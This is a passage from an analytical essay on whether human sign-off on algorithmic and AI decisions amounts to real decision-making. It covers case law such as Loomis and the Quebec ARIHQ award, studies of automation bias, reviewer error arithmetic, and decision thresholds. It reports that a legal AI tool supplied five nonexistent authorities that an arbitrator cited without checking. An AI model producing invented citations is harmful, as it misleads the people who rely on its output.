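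Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the workings of COMPAS as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also said that a score built from data about groups of offenders could not support an individual sentence, and he objected to the tool's use of gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because the trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including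 that the method is secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool overstates the risk for minority offenders.

If the score counts for anything, it will sometimes decide the sentence when the other considerations are close. If a judge may never let it do so, it can only confirm what he already thought, and he could have saved the cost of the assessment. If he may, some sentences will depend on the score because the other reasons wouldn't have supported them on their own. The court seems to have wanted the score to matter a little without affecting the outcome of any case.

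The trial judge's assurance is also weak evidence. He gave it after seeing the score, and people can't reliably tell what they would have thought without information they already had. He was probably sincere, but he could still have been wrong about the score's effect.

Still, the demand for independent reasons gives Loomis something specific to challenge, which the SCHUFA test would not. The EU court looked at how the bank usually treated low scores, which is useful for regulating a credit agency but reveals little about OQ's own application. The Wisconsin court looked at the reasons for Loomis's own sentence. He could read those reasons and dispute the judge's account of the shooting or of his criminal record, even though he could not inspect COMPAS.

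### An award with no real authorities

The Quebec Superior Court's April 2026 judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* goes further into what a decision-maker has to do personally. A care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. Osman said it had kept beds available from 2019 but received no residents, and no money, until July 2022. The authority refused to pay in 2021. The national agreement governing the contract gave Osman 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, gave notice in August 2024.

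The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names in the agreement. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim because the notice came about two and a half years after the deadline. His award cited an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award in support of strict contractual deadlines, but none of the five existed. The reference numbers for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award did not exist. The five were the only authorities Jeanniot relied on for his own reasoning, since the other cases in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

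ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They couldn't get it annulled by showing that Jeanniot had misread the law, because a Quebec court may not review the merits of an arbitration award, even if its legal reasoning is weak. They argued instead that the deadline was contrary to public policy. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument, noting that the Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice requirement in a construction contract. So Jeanniot's result may well have been correct.

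The other argument succeeded. Sheehan found, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the outcome. Sheehan didn't require expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI, because the invented authorities were enough. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim for the same reason.

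The health authority had pointed out that the use of AI isn't on the statutory list of grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that a significant departure from the procedure the parties had agreed on is a ground, and that this procedure included having the arbitrator they chose make the decision. He reasoned that arbitrators have to keep their deliberations secret, which is meant to ensure that an award reflects their opinion alone, and that the public has to be able to trust the process. He also held that writing out the reasons is part of making the decision, since people often discover only while writing that their first impression was wrong, and someone who has a program write the reasons loses that check.

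Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues, and refer to notes that the lawyers have prepared, as long as they stay responsible for the drafting and nobody else takes control of it. He thought a reliable AI tool was acceptable on similar terms. The law has long allowed judges to rely on other people's work without giving those people the authority to judge. The defect in this case had little to do with computers, since a clerk who made up five authorities would presumably have put the award at risk too.

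The authority also relied on Canadian immigration cases in which the Federal Court refused to overturn decisions officers had made using Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool. Sheehan distinguished those cases because Chinook displays an applicant's file in a more convenient form, and the evidence showed that the officer had made the decision.

Jeanniot's account doesn't appear in the judgment. According to Mayer Brown, he told the journal Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He then asked a legal AI tool to add further authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He acknowledged he hadn't checked them and said he had trusted the service in good faith.

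If that is accurate, "delegated" seems too strong. The software would have supplied support for a conclusion Jeanniot had already reached, and the invented references would prove that he didn't check his authorities, but not that he let the program decide. Sheehan's better point is that the authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably think Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked them up. This holds even on Jeanniot's version. He gave the parties reasons that were not his reasons for deciding and that could not have supported anyone's decision.

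Sheehan said that an award with wrong references, or one drafted with AI, won't always be set aside. A court might uphold it if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He added that the result could be different on an appeal or in judicial review, where a court can ask whether the decision itself was right or reasonable and might let it stand despite a procedural fault. The benefits claimant would usually be bringing one of those challenges. If the agency's reasons were defective but there was plenty of evidence that she forged the lease, a court might let the decision stand.

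A US court dismissed *LaPaglia v. Valve* on jurisdictional grounds, so these points remain untested in the United States. According to droitnumerique.cd's *N°10 I NEWS JURITECH* (2025), LaPaglia claimed that the arbitrator had relied too heavily on ChatGPT to write critical parts of the award and had therefore exceeded his powers, one of the few grounds on which a US court can set an award aside. It is still unclear how much help an American arbitrator may take from a program, and how a losing party could prove that he took too much. ARIHQ could point to citations that anyone could look up, but an arbitrator who let a program decide the case and then checked every citation would leave much less evidence.

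### What an official has to find out

An official can write his own reasons and still know too little to rely on the tool. A rule in English public law may apply here. It comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives, which take everyone. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it very little time to select pupils for the coming year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

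The House of Lords ruled against him. As Samiul Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. He therefore couldn't know whether the council's plan was unreasonable or merely difficult.

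Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty. Samiul Huq argues that when an official uses AI, the duty covers the tool as well as the case. If the tool materially influences the decision, the authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether it is suitable for the purpose and how reliable it is. How much the authority has to find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool.

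In the benefits case, this would require the agency not only to read the claimant's file but also to know what the tool learned from and whether anyone had tested it on claims like hers. The tool in the earlier example was accurate overall but misjudged most claims from people who had just moved house. An official who knew this would be suspicious of a 0.7 for a recent mover. If he knew only the overall figure, he would be relying on the tool where it was least reliable, however carefully he read the rest of the file.

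The duty is less demanding than it sounds, though. A public authority largely decides for itself how far to inquire. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An agency with one respectable test report from the vendor might meet this standard even if the report didn't mention people who had moved.

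Paul Craig, a leading writer on English administrative law, therefore doubts that the standard is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a tool, the more it needs information about that tool to decide rationally. His view has some force, since courts have said that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for good information. But a claimant who relied on his argument today would be asking the court to go further than the existing cases.

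A single caseworker can't be expected to test software, and doesn't have to, because the duty falls on the authority. But the authority has to tell the caseworker what it knows. If the test results stay with the procurement team, the authority may have made its inquiries while the person who decides knows nothing about the tool except the score it gives.

### Advice or decision

These cases give four tests of whether the benefits agency's tool only advises: how much it influences outcomes, whether the caseworker can depart from its assessment, what information he has, and whether the reasons for the decision are his own.

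The ruling in SCHUFA depended on how much the score influenced the decision, and an agency can measure that influence. Suppose that 1,000 claims score 0.7 and the caseworkers stop 980 of the payments. If the tool is well calibrated, about 300 of those claimants are honest, and the caseworkers have cleared at most 20 of them. Either they aren't looking or the files don't contain the information they need to identify the rest. If the score had been 0.98, the same 980 stops could have been the result of careful work. So whether a high rate of agreement is suspicious depends on how often the tool is wrong.

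The power to depart from the tool has to exist in practice as well as in the staff manual. A caseworker has less freedom than the manual suggests if he can stop a payment with one click but needs his manager's approval to continue it, or if he has four minutes per file. Experiments can test whether people use this freedom, but only when they have it.

Without information, a caseworker who disagrees with the tool is only guessing. He needs to know something about the claim that the tool lacked, or enough about the tool to know when to distrust it. Without either, he could overrule the score often enough to meet any requirement of independence, but the claimants would be worse off.

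The requirement that he own his reasons is the hardest to state properly. *Loomis* requires reasons that would support the result without the score, which makes the score almost redundant. A more realistic requirement is that the caseworker can explain why he relied on the score in this case and has checked whatever he presents as support. He could meet it by saying, "The tool found that the lease and the address register disagree, I phoned her, and she gave me two different moving dates." Saying "Her score was 0.7" would not be enough, because that reason applies equally to every claimant with that score, including the honest ones.

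An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. By his own account, Jeanniot had complete freedom and reached his own conclusion, but he hadn't checked the authorities he gave for it. Different people are also able to apply different tests. Only the agency or a regulator can see the pattern across a thousand claims, and the claimant will rarely find out how long the caseworker spent on hers. The reasons are what she can examine herself, so she has most to lose if the agency lets a caseworker sign reasons he has neither written nor checked.

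## Whether human sign-off is a real decision

A caseworker who signs off on a stopped payment may be checking the case and rejecting the tool's output if it is wrong. He may also be supplying the legal authority to stop the payment, if the law gives that power to officials and not to software. His approval can supply that authority without catching any mistakes, as when an official approves two hundred stops in a morning, finds no errors, and all two hundred payments stop.

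Researchers have measured how well reviewers catch errors in hospitals, courts and banks. It is harder to measure whether a signature amounts to a decision, because that depends on what the signer knew and could have done differently.

### When review makes a good tool worse

The caseworker who raised the number of correct claims from 900 to 940 in 1,000 corrected 40 of the tool's 100 mistakes and, unrealistically, never overruled it when it was right. If he also overturned 5% of the 900 correct outputs, he would add 45 mistakes, and the number of correct claims would fall to 895, slightly fewer than the tool gets right alone.

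The general calculation needs three numbers. Let *e* be the share of cases that the tool gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that he wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

where the part before the plus sign is the errors he misses and the part after it is the errors he adds. Take a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The result is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0775. Over 10,000 claims, the tool alone makes 500 mistakes, while the tool and the reviewer together make 775. He has fixed 200 and added 475.

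This reviewer leaves 95% of the correct outputs alone, so he isn't especially careless. But there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces many new errors. Review helps only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, he has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. He is eight times as likely, which is enough only when the tool is wrong in more than one case in nine. So if the agency buys a more accurate tool, a reviewer who used to improve the results may make them worse, even if he reviews in the same way as before.

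Review does much better where the tool is unsure. If the tool is well calibrated, about three in ten claims that score 0.7 are honest. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 proposed stops with that score, he clears 120 of the 300 honest claims and 35 of the 700 fraudulent ones, so mistakes fall from 300 to 215. Most people would also think it worse to stop an honest claimant's rent money than to miss a fraud, which strengthens the case for checking these stops in particular.

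### Doctors and caseworkers with an AI adviser

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In the formula, it means a low *c*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces the idea to research on aviation and monitoring tasks, where people missed problems the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. The bias has persisted with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users have to account for their choices.

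*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and set the error rate, so the size of the drop may be different in a real clinic. But these were specialists who could examine the image themselves, and a caseworker looking at a score has less to go on.

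The evidence on language models is more mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Doctors can also underuse a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

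One possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over a tool even when the tool is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats it as the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a tool too often. Another is that the doctors didn't know how to use the model well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which doctors' performance improved modestly with GPT-4, and other work suggesting that training in AI or a more collaborative way of working may bring larger gains.

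*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassuring evidence from a real clinic. It checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes by trying to tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This worked hardly better than guessing, and the paper concluded that the doctors weren't simply adopting what the model wrote. But the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot's clinical content altogether, so it is only weak evidence of how they would treat advice that mattered to their decision.

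The closest evidence to the housing claim is more limited. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the US, mentions a randomised trial in which caseworkers had a chatbot to help them answer factual questions. The chatbot could help them when it was accurate, but a caseworker with a fraud score needs to know what to do when the score is wrong.

According to Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in 2024 and found that people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform whichever was better alone, although the results varied across tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because people can fall short of it even when AI improves their work. An agency could truthfully report that its caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the tool than they did without it, even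 if the tool alone would have made fewer still.

### Following the tool for some people and not others

Reviewers may also accept an output more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. It differs from automation bias because a reviewer can be willing to overrule a tool and still believe it whenever it predicts that a person from a stereotyped minority will do badly. The reviewer might treat a human adviser's opinion the same way.

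Human review did not filter out a tool's discrimination in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some participants used a system designed to be fair, and others used a discriminatory one. Participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases whichever system they had. They were not simply approving every recommendation, but they were no more likely to reject the discriminatory system's advice than the fair system's. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

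If a reviewer overturns wrong and correct outputs equally often, *c* equals *w* in the formula. He then makes the results worse whenever the tool is right more than half the time, and the damage grows the more often he overrules it. The European experiment shows that a large number of overrides can mean very little, but it doesn't give values for *c* and *w* because it compared whole systems rather than individual right and wrong answers.

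### What judges do with risk scores

Judges have had statistical risk scores for much longer than caseworkers have had language models, and they use them in real cases. The best test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation only in a randomly chosen set of hearings.

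Such a trial can't count mistakes directly, because nobody can know whether a person who had to post bail would have offended if the judge had released them on a signature. But randomisation makes the groups similar enough to compare their numbers of mistakes. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *X* would offend if released on a signature. Without the tool, the judge sets bail for 250 people, and 100 of the others offend. The other *X* − 100 potential offenders are among the 250, so bail was unnecessary for 350 − *X* people. Adding the 100 who offended gives 450 − *X* mistakes. If the judge with the tool sets bail for 260 people and 90 of the others offend, the total is 440 − *X*. The judge therefore makes ten fewer mistakes with the tool, whatever *X* is.

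In the trial, the recommendations made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases when he or she had not seen it, and in about 24% after seeing it. When they disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool deciding alone would have tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed bail on more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

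In Dane County, leaving the judge free to disagree with the tool avoided mistakes that the tool would have made, although giving the judge the tool did not prevent any mistakes. This result comes from one county and one fairly simple tool, and a better tool might reverse it.

Judges in Virginia departed from a risk score for a reason that the score left out. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the state's courts, which began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. A score below a cut-off produced a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores clearly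 influenced judges. Yet fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion received it, and there was no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young offenders, whose age raises their scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that using the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones, and that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. This leniency may count as error if the aim is only to predict reoffending. But sentences also reflect blame, and courts have long held that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same act, so on that view the judges were correcting the tool. The values of *c* and *w* therefore depend on what the decision is meant to achieve, and a tool's developer may have assumed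 a purpose that the official has good reason to reject.

Judges' discretion also helped widen the gap between sentences for black and white defendants in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. Judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a black defendant with the same score, which looks like selective adherence outside the laboratory. The gap also grew because black defendants had higher scores. There was no sign of a wider gap across the state as a whole, though the estimates could not rule out a moderate one.

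In the published version of the study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac reach the same general conclusion, reporting no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Judges who sign whatever the software recommends are therefore not the main problem in these courts, but we can't assume the same of caseworkers in a benefits office. Judges sit in public, have high status and may have to face voters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to account for one's choices to others reduces automation bias. It also cites studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased reliance on the tool, and a caseworker with a daily quota of fraud alerts faces both.

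### Why override rates mislead

An agency that wants to show that its caseworkers are really deciding will probably count how often they overrule the tool, but that count is hard to interpret.

Two reviewers can override a tool equally often and have opposite effects on its error rate. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who overturns all of its mistakes and nothing else has an override rate of 5% and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overturns one output in twenty at random has the same override rate but almost doubles the error rate, to 9.5%. A third reviewer who approves everything leaves the error rate at 5%, and so does less harm than the one who overturns outputs at random.

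A careful reviewer seldom needs to overrule an accurate tool, so a low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't checking its output. Official guidance can still push agencies towards more overrides. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some guidance treats a high rate of agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Staff who know that an auditor expects disagreement can easily override some recommendations just to meet that expectation.

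Review times are a little more informative, at least when they are very short. Two hundred approvals in a four-hour morning leave an average of 72 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to phone anyone. Long review times are less informative, because a caseworker who keeps a file open for twenty minutes may have been away from the desk for fifteen of them.

A better test is to give reviewers some cases whose right answers the agency already knows, including ones the tool got wrong, and see which outputs they overturn. This gives direct estimates of *c* and *w*. Writers in The Parliament Magazine argue that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked.

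### When the software chooses the reasons

A caseworker who has read the file carefully may still be unable to decide for the reasons he thinks are right, because the software has no place to enter them. At the US Social Security Administration, for example, disability examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool when they first decide a claim. It takes them through the five steps of the legal test on a series of screens with required fields, then turns their answers into a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation. This document becomes the agency's official explanation and a large part of what a court later reviews.

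*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that eCAT affects which reasons examiners can give, although the legal test hasn't changed. With version 9.0, the agency prevented examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct the result of a claim by changing the software's settings, without amending the regulation.

The agency may well have been preventing a common mistake, and blocking a mistake in advance is better than hoping a reviewer will notice it. But an examiner who thought the rule properly settled a claim could no longer decide on that basis. A judge reading the official explanation couldn't tell whether the examiner had considered the rule and rejected it or never had the option of using it.

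Immigration and Customs Enforcement made a blunter change when it removed the "release" recommendation from the tool it uses to assess people in immigration custody. Talbert cites an estimate that this cut releases by half. He thinks agencies should at least disclose such design features and consider consulting the public before making changes that remove lines of reasoning or shift many outcomes.

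The benefits agency could cause the same trouble with a drop-down menu. Suppose a caseworker who wants to continue a payment despite a high score has to choose between "identity confirmed" and "error in bank data". He has phoned the claimant and believes she moved in March and forgot to tell the agency. Neither option fits, so he must either enter a false reason or approve the stop. If he approves it, the agency's records will show another case where a human agreed with the tool.

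### What the signature adds

The error rates do not determine whether a signature gives an output authority. A mistaken decision can still be binding, and an official who approves everything a very accurate tool proposes may make very few errors without deciding anything. Tasioulas wants a person to take responsibility for each ruling, so he could accept the reviewer who raises the number of mistakes from 500 to 775. He would then have to explain to the 275 additional people affected why having a person take responsibility justified the extra mistakes.

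Hill describes a less obvious way that sign-off can fail to be a real decision. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. They all do competent work, but the assumptions and doubts in the original may have been lost along the way. Hill calls this a formation–authorisation gap, where the person who authorises the decision lacks grounds that were available when others formed the judgement. His article is theoretical, and he does not measure how often this happens.

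The benefits agency would have this gap if the caseworker never saw its test results for people who had recently moved. Other people can also intervene before the last official signs. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial services and courts across eight US jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the risk tool. The last official to sign may not know what was changed earlier or who changed it.

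A tool can also lend authority to the person using it. Virginia also used risk scores for sex offenders, and although the rules only allowed longer sentences for those at high risk, sentences fell overall. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more when someone they release commits a crime than when they jail someone who would have been harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically when they wanted to be lenient. This is only a hypothesis, but a caseworker might likewise point to a score of 0.7 when a claimant complains.

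### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They assume that people can do this effectively, and he argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts that assumption. Reviewers defer to tools when they shouldn't, and when they do overrule them, they usually make the result worse. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

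Green thinks rules requiring human review are worse than useless, because they make bad tools acceptable. When a legislature worries that a tool is inaccurate or ignores something important, it adds a requirement for human review and stops worrying, even though the tool hasn't changed. He argues that if officials can't trust a tool without overriding it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He also argues that if the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* would not have allowed COMPAS scores without a judge's oversight, there was little evidence to justify allowing them with it.

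Agencies can also describe the same tool differently to different audiences. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but when the public objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green adds that rules requiring staff review move the blame for errors from the people who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

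Green's account of the harm to public debate is convincing, but his view of reviewers is too pessimistic, or at least out of date. The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, and Green cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. If people usually make a tool's results worse, one could also conclude that the agency should let the tool decide alone, which Green does not want. He would instead have the agency show in writing, before adopting a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. That burden of proof seems right, provided that the old way of deciding has to meet it too, since the caseworkers without a tool got 200 claims in 1,000 wrong and nobody asked them for a written justification.

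The usual reply to Green is that reviewers fail because of their working conditions, which an agency can change. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that tools that gave people a direct answer led them to rely on the tool more over time, and that these users missed even obvious errors when the tool later went wrong. He wants agencies to give staff enough time for scrutiny, train them in how people make decisions with such tools, and make sure they can use their right to overrule the tool in practice. He also wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot failures after months of using it.

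Some of the obvious improvements don't work. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Spatola mentions an analysis that helps explain why: people use an explanation when following it is easier than doing the task themselves and they have something to gain from checking. In a benefits office, a list of forty variables and their weights wouldn't meet those conditions, but a note that the lease and the address register give different dates would, because the caseworker can ring the claimant and ask.

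Proper review also costs money. If the tool proposes 1,000 stops a week and each takes twenty minutes to check, the agency needs about 333 hours of review a week, or nine full-time caseworkers. The agency probably bought the tool to avoid paying them. If it won't pay for proper review, it should admit that the decisions are automated, so that claimants at least get whatever rights the law attaches to automated decisions.

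## What a probability leaves undecided

Suppose the benefits agency pays for proper review and buys a perfectly calibrated tool, so the caseworker can trust the claimant's score of 0.7. He still can't tell from the score alone whether to stop her payment, because that also depends on how bad it would be to stop it wrongly or to continue it wrongly.

### Where a threshold comes from

The caseworker can wrongly stop an honest claimant's payment, at a cost of *W*, or miss a fraud by continuing to pay, at a cost of *M*. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is fraudulent. Stopping the payment is a mistake only if she is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Continuing is a mistake only if she is not, so its expected cost is *pM*. Stopping costs less on average when

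*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*

or, after rearranging, when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the probability of fraud is 0.7, then on the same evidence the claimant loses her rent money under the 1:1 ratio and keeps it under the 9:1 ratio. The agency's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 1.5:1, even if nobody there has discussed how the two mistakes compare.

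The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives standards of proof in court in the same way. A ratio of 1:1 might suit a civil dispute and 9:1 a criminal trial, because many people think convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty. The entry notes that this leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. The formula can include them if *W* is the full difference in value between wrongly stopping a payment and rightly continuing it, and *M* is the full difference between wrongly continuing a payment and rightly stopping it. But then someone must also decide how much catching a fraud is worth beyond the money it saves.

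The formula also assumes that the caseworker can only stop the payment or continue it. If *W* is 1.5, *M* is 1 and the score is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.45 for stopping and 0.7 for continuing, so he should stop the payment. But if phoning her would settle the matter and add a loss of 0.1, he should do that first.

### Who sets the costs

Suppose a missed fraud costs the agency £900 in rent it shouldn't have paid, and a wrongful stop costs it £100 in staff time on the appeal. If the agency counts only these expenses, the threshold is 100/(100 + 900), or 0.1, and it would stop payments even where almost nine in ten of the claimants are honest. If it also counts the harm to the claimant, including the risk of eviction, and values that harm at £8,000, the threshold rises to 0.9. Both calculations are correct, but the agency has a reason to prefer the lower threshold, since most of the cost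 of a wrongful stop (*W*) falls on the claimant and most of the cost of a missed fraud (*M*) falls on its own budget.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) observe in *Against Predictive Optimization* that for most uses of predictive tools there is no consensus on how to weigh false alarms against misses. They add that government agencies often fail to see that buying such a tool hands policy-making to its developers. A legislature with the power to set the ratio could take the decision about how much an eviction matters back from private firms. If it fixed *W* at four times *M* in advance, the threshold would be 0.8.

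That settles who chooses, but *W* still differs between claimants. A wrongful stop is a nuisance for someone with six months' savings and a disaster for someone already behind on the rent. A single threshold applies the same rule to everyone but exposes some claimants to much greater harm, while a threshold that varies with hardship requires someone to judge the hardship. Legal scholars similarly dispute whether a murder charge should need stronger proof than petty theft. A general threshold with an exception for hardship seems reasonable, but the exception brings back some of the individual judgement that the threshold was meant to replace.

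A threshold also does little to control a tool if the developer can change what the score measures. If the developer starts labelling late forms as fraud in the tool's training data, more claims will cross the 0.8 threshold even though the law hasn't changed.

Even calibration involves a choice, because it can conflict with treating honest people in different groups equally. Wang and colleagues cite theorems showing that when fraud is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated tool can't ensure equal rates of false alarms in both. Suppose 1,000 claimants have recently moved and 1,000 have not, and the tool gives every claim a fraud probability of either 0.7 or 0.1. It gives 0.7 to 400 of the movers and 100 of the others, and the agency stops those payments. Because the tool is calibrated in each group, three in ten of those claimants are honest, so the agency stops payments to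 120 honest movers and 30 honest people who stayed put. In total, 660 of the movers and 840 of the others are honest. An honest mover therefore has about an 18% chance of losing her payment, compared with under 4% for an honest person who stayed put.

The agency could bring those rates closer together by setting a higher threshold for movers, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently. Legislators can decide which kind of equality matters more, but only if someone tells them they need to choose.

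### A thousand spectators and 499 tickets

Suppose a legislature has settled all of this and set the threshold at 0.5, the usual reading of the civil standard of proof. L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 gatecrasher case casts doubt on whether passing the threshold is enough. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator, John. The probability that he got in without paying is 0.501, which is above the threshold.

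Most people think the organisers should lose. If they can win against John, they can win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten people bought tickets. The probability that John didn't pay is then 0.99, and a finding against him still seems wrong.

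However, a court that refuses to rely on the numbers can make many more mistakes. In the ten-ticket version, a court that found against all 1,000 spectators would make ten mistakes, and one that dismissed every claim would make 990, so dismissing the claims requires a reason good enough to justify 980 extra mistakes. Some legal scholars regard the preference for witnesses over statistics as a bias, partly because eyewitnesses are often unreliable. Krauss (2022) argues that epistemic considerations other than accuracy don't show that statistical evidence is insufficient for a finding of liability.

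Judith Jarvis Thomson looked for that reason in causation, arguing that evidence against an individual must have an appropriate causal connection to what that individual did. Seeing John climb the fence leads a guard to report it. If John is guilty, the organisers' figure of 499 comes from other people's purchases. Enoch and colleagues object that Thomson relies on a causal theory of knowledge, which they and most other philosophers now reject. People know that there is no largest prime number, though that fact doesn't cause anything. It is also hard to say which causal connections are appropriate. If John didn't pay, that is part of why the figure is 499 and not 500.

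Enoch and colleagues propose sensitivity instead. A person's belief is sensitive if they would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it has lost until she sees the results in the newspaper, even though its chance of winning was tiny. If her ticket had won, she would still have believed it had lost before she opened the paper, but the paper would probably have printed her number. A finding against John in the ten-ticket version resembles the belief based on the odds, because the court would still have found against him if he had been one of the few who paid.

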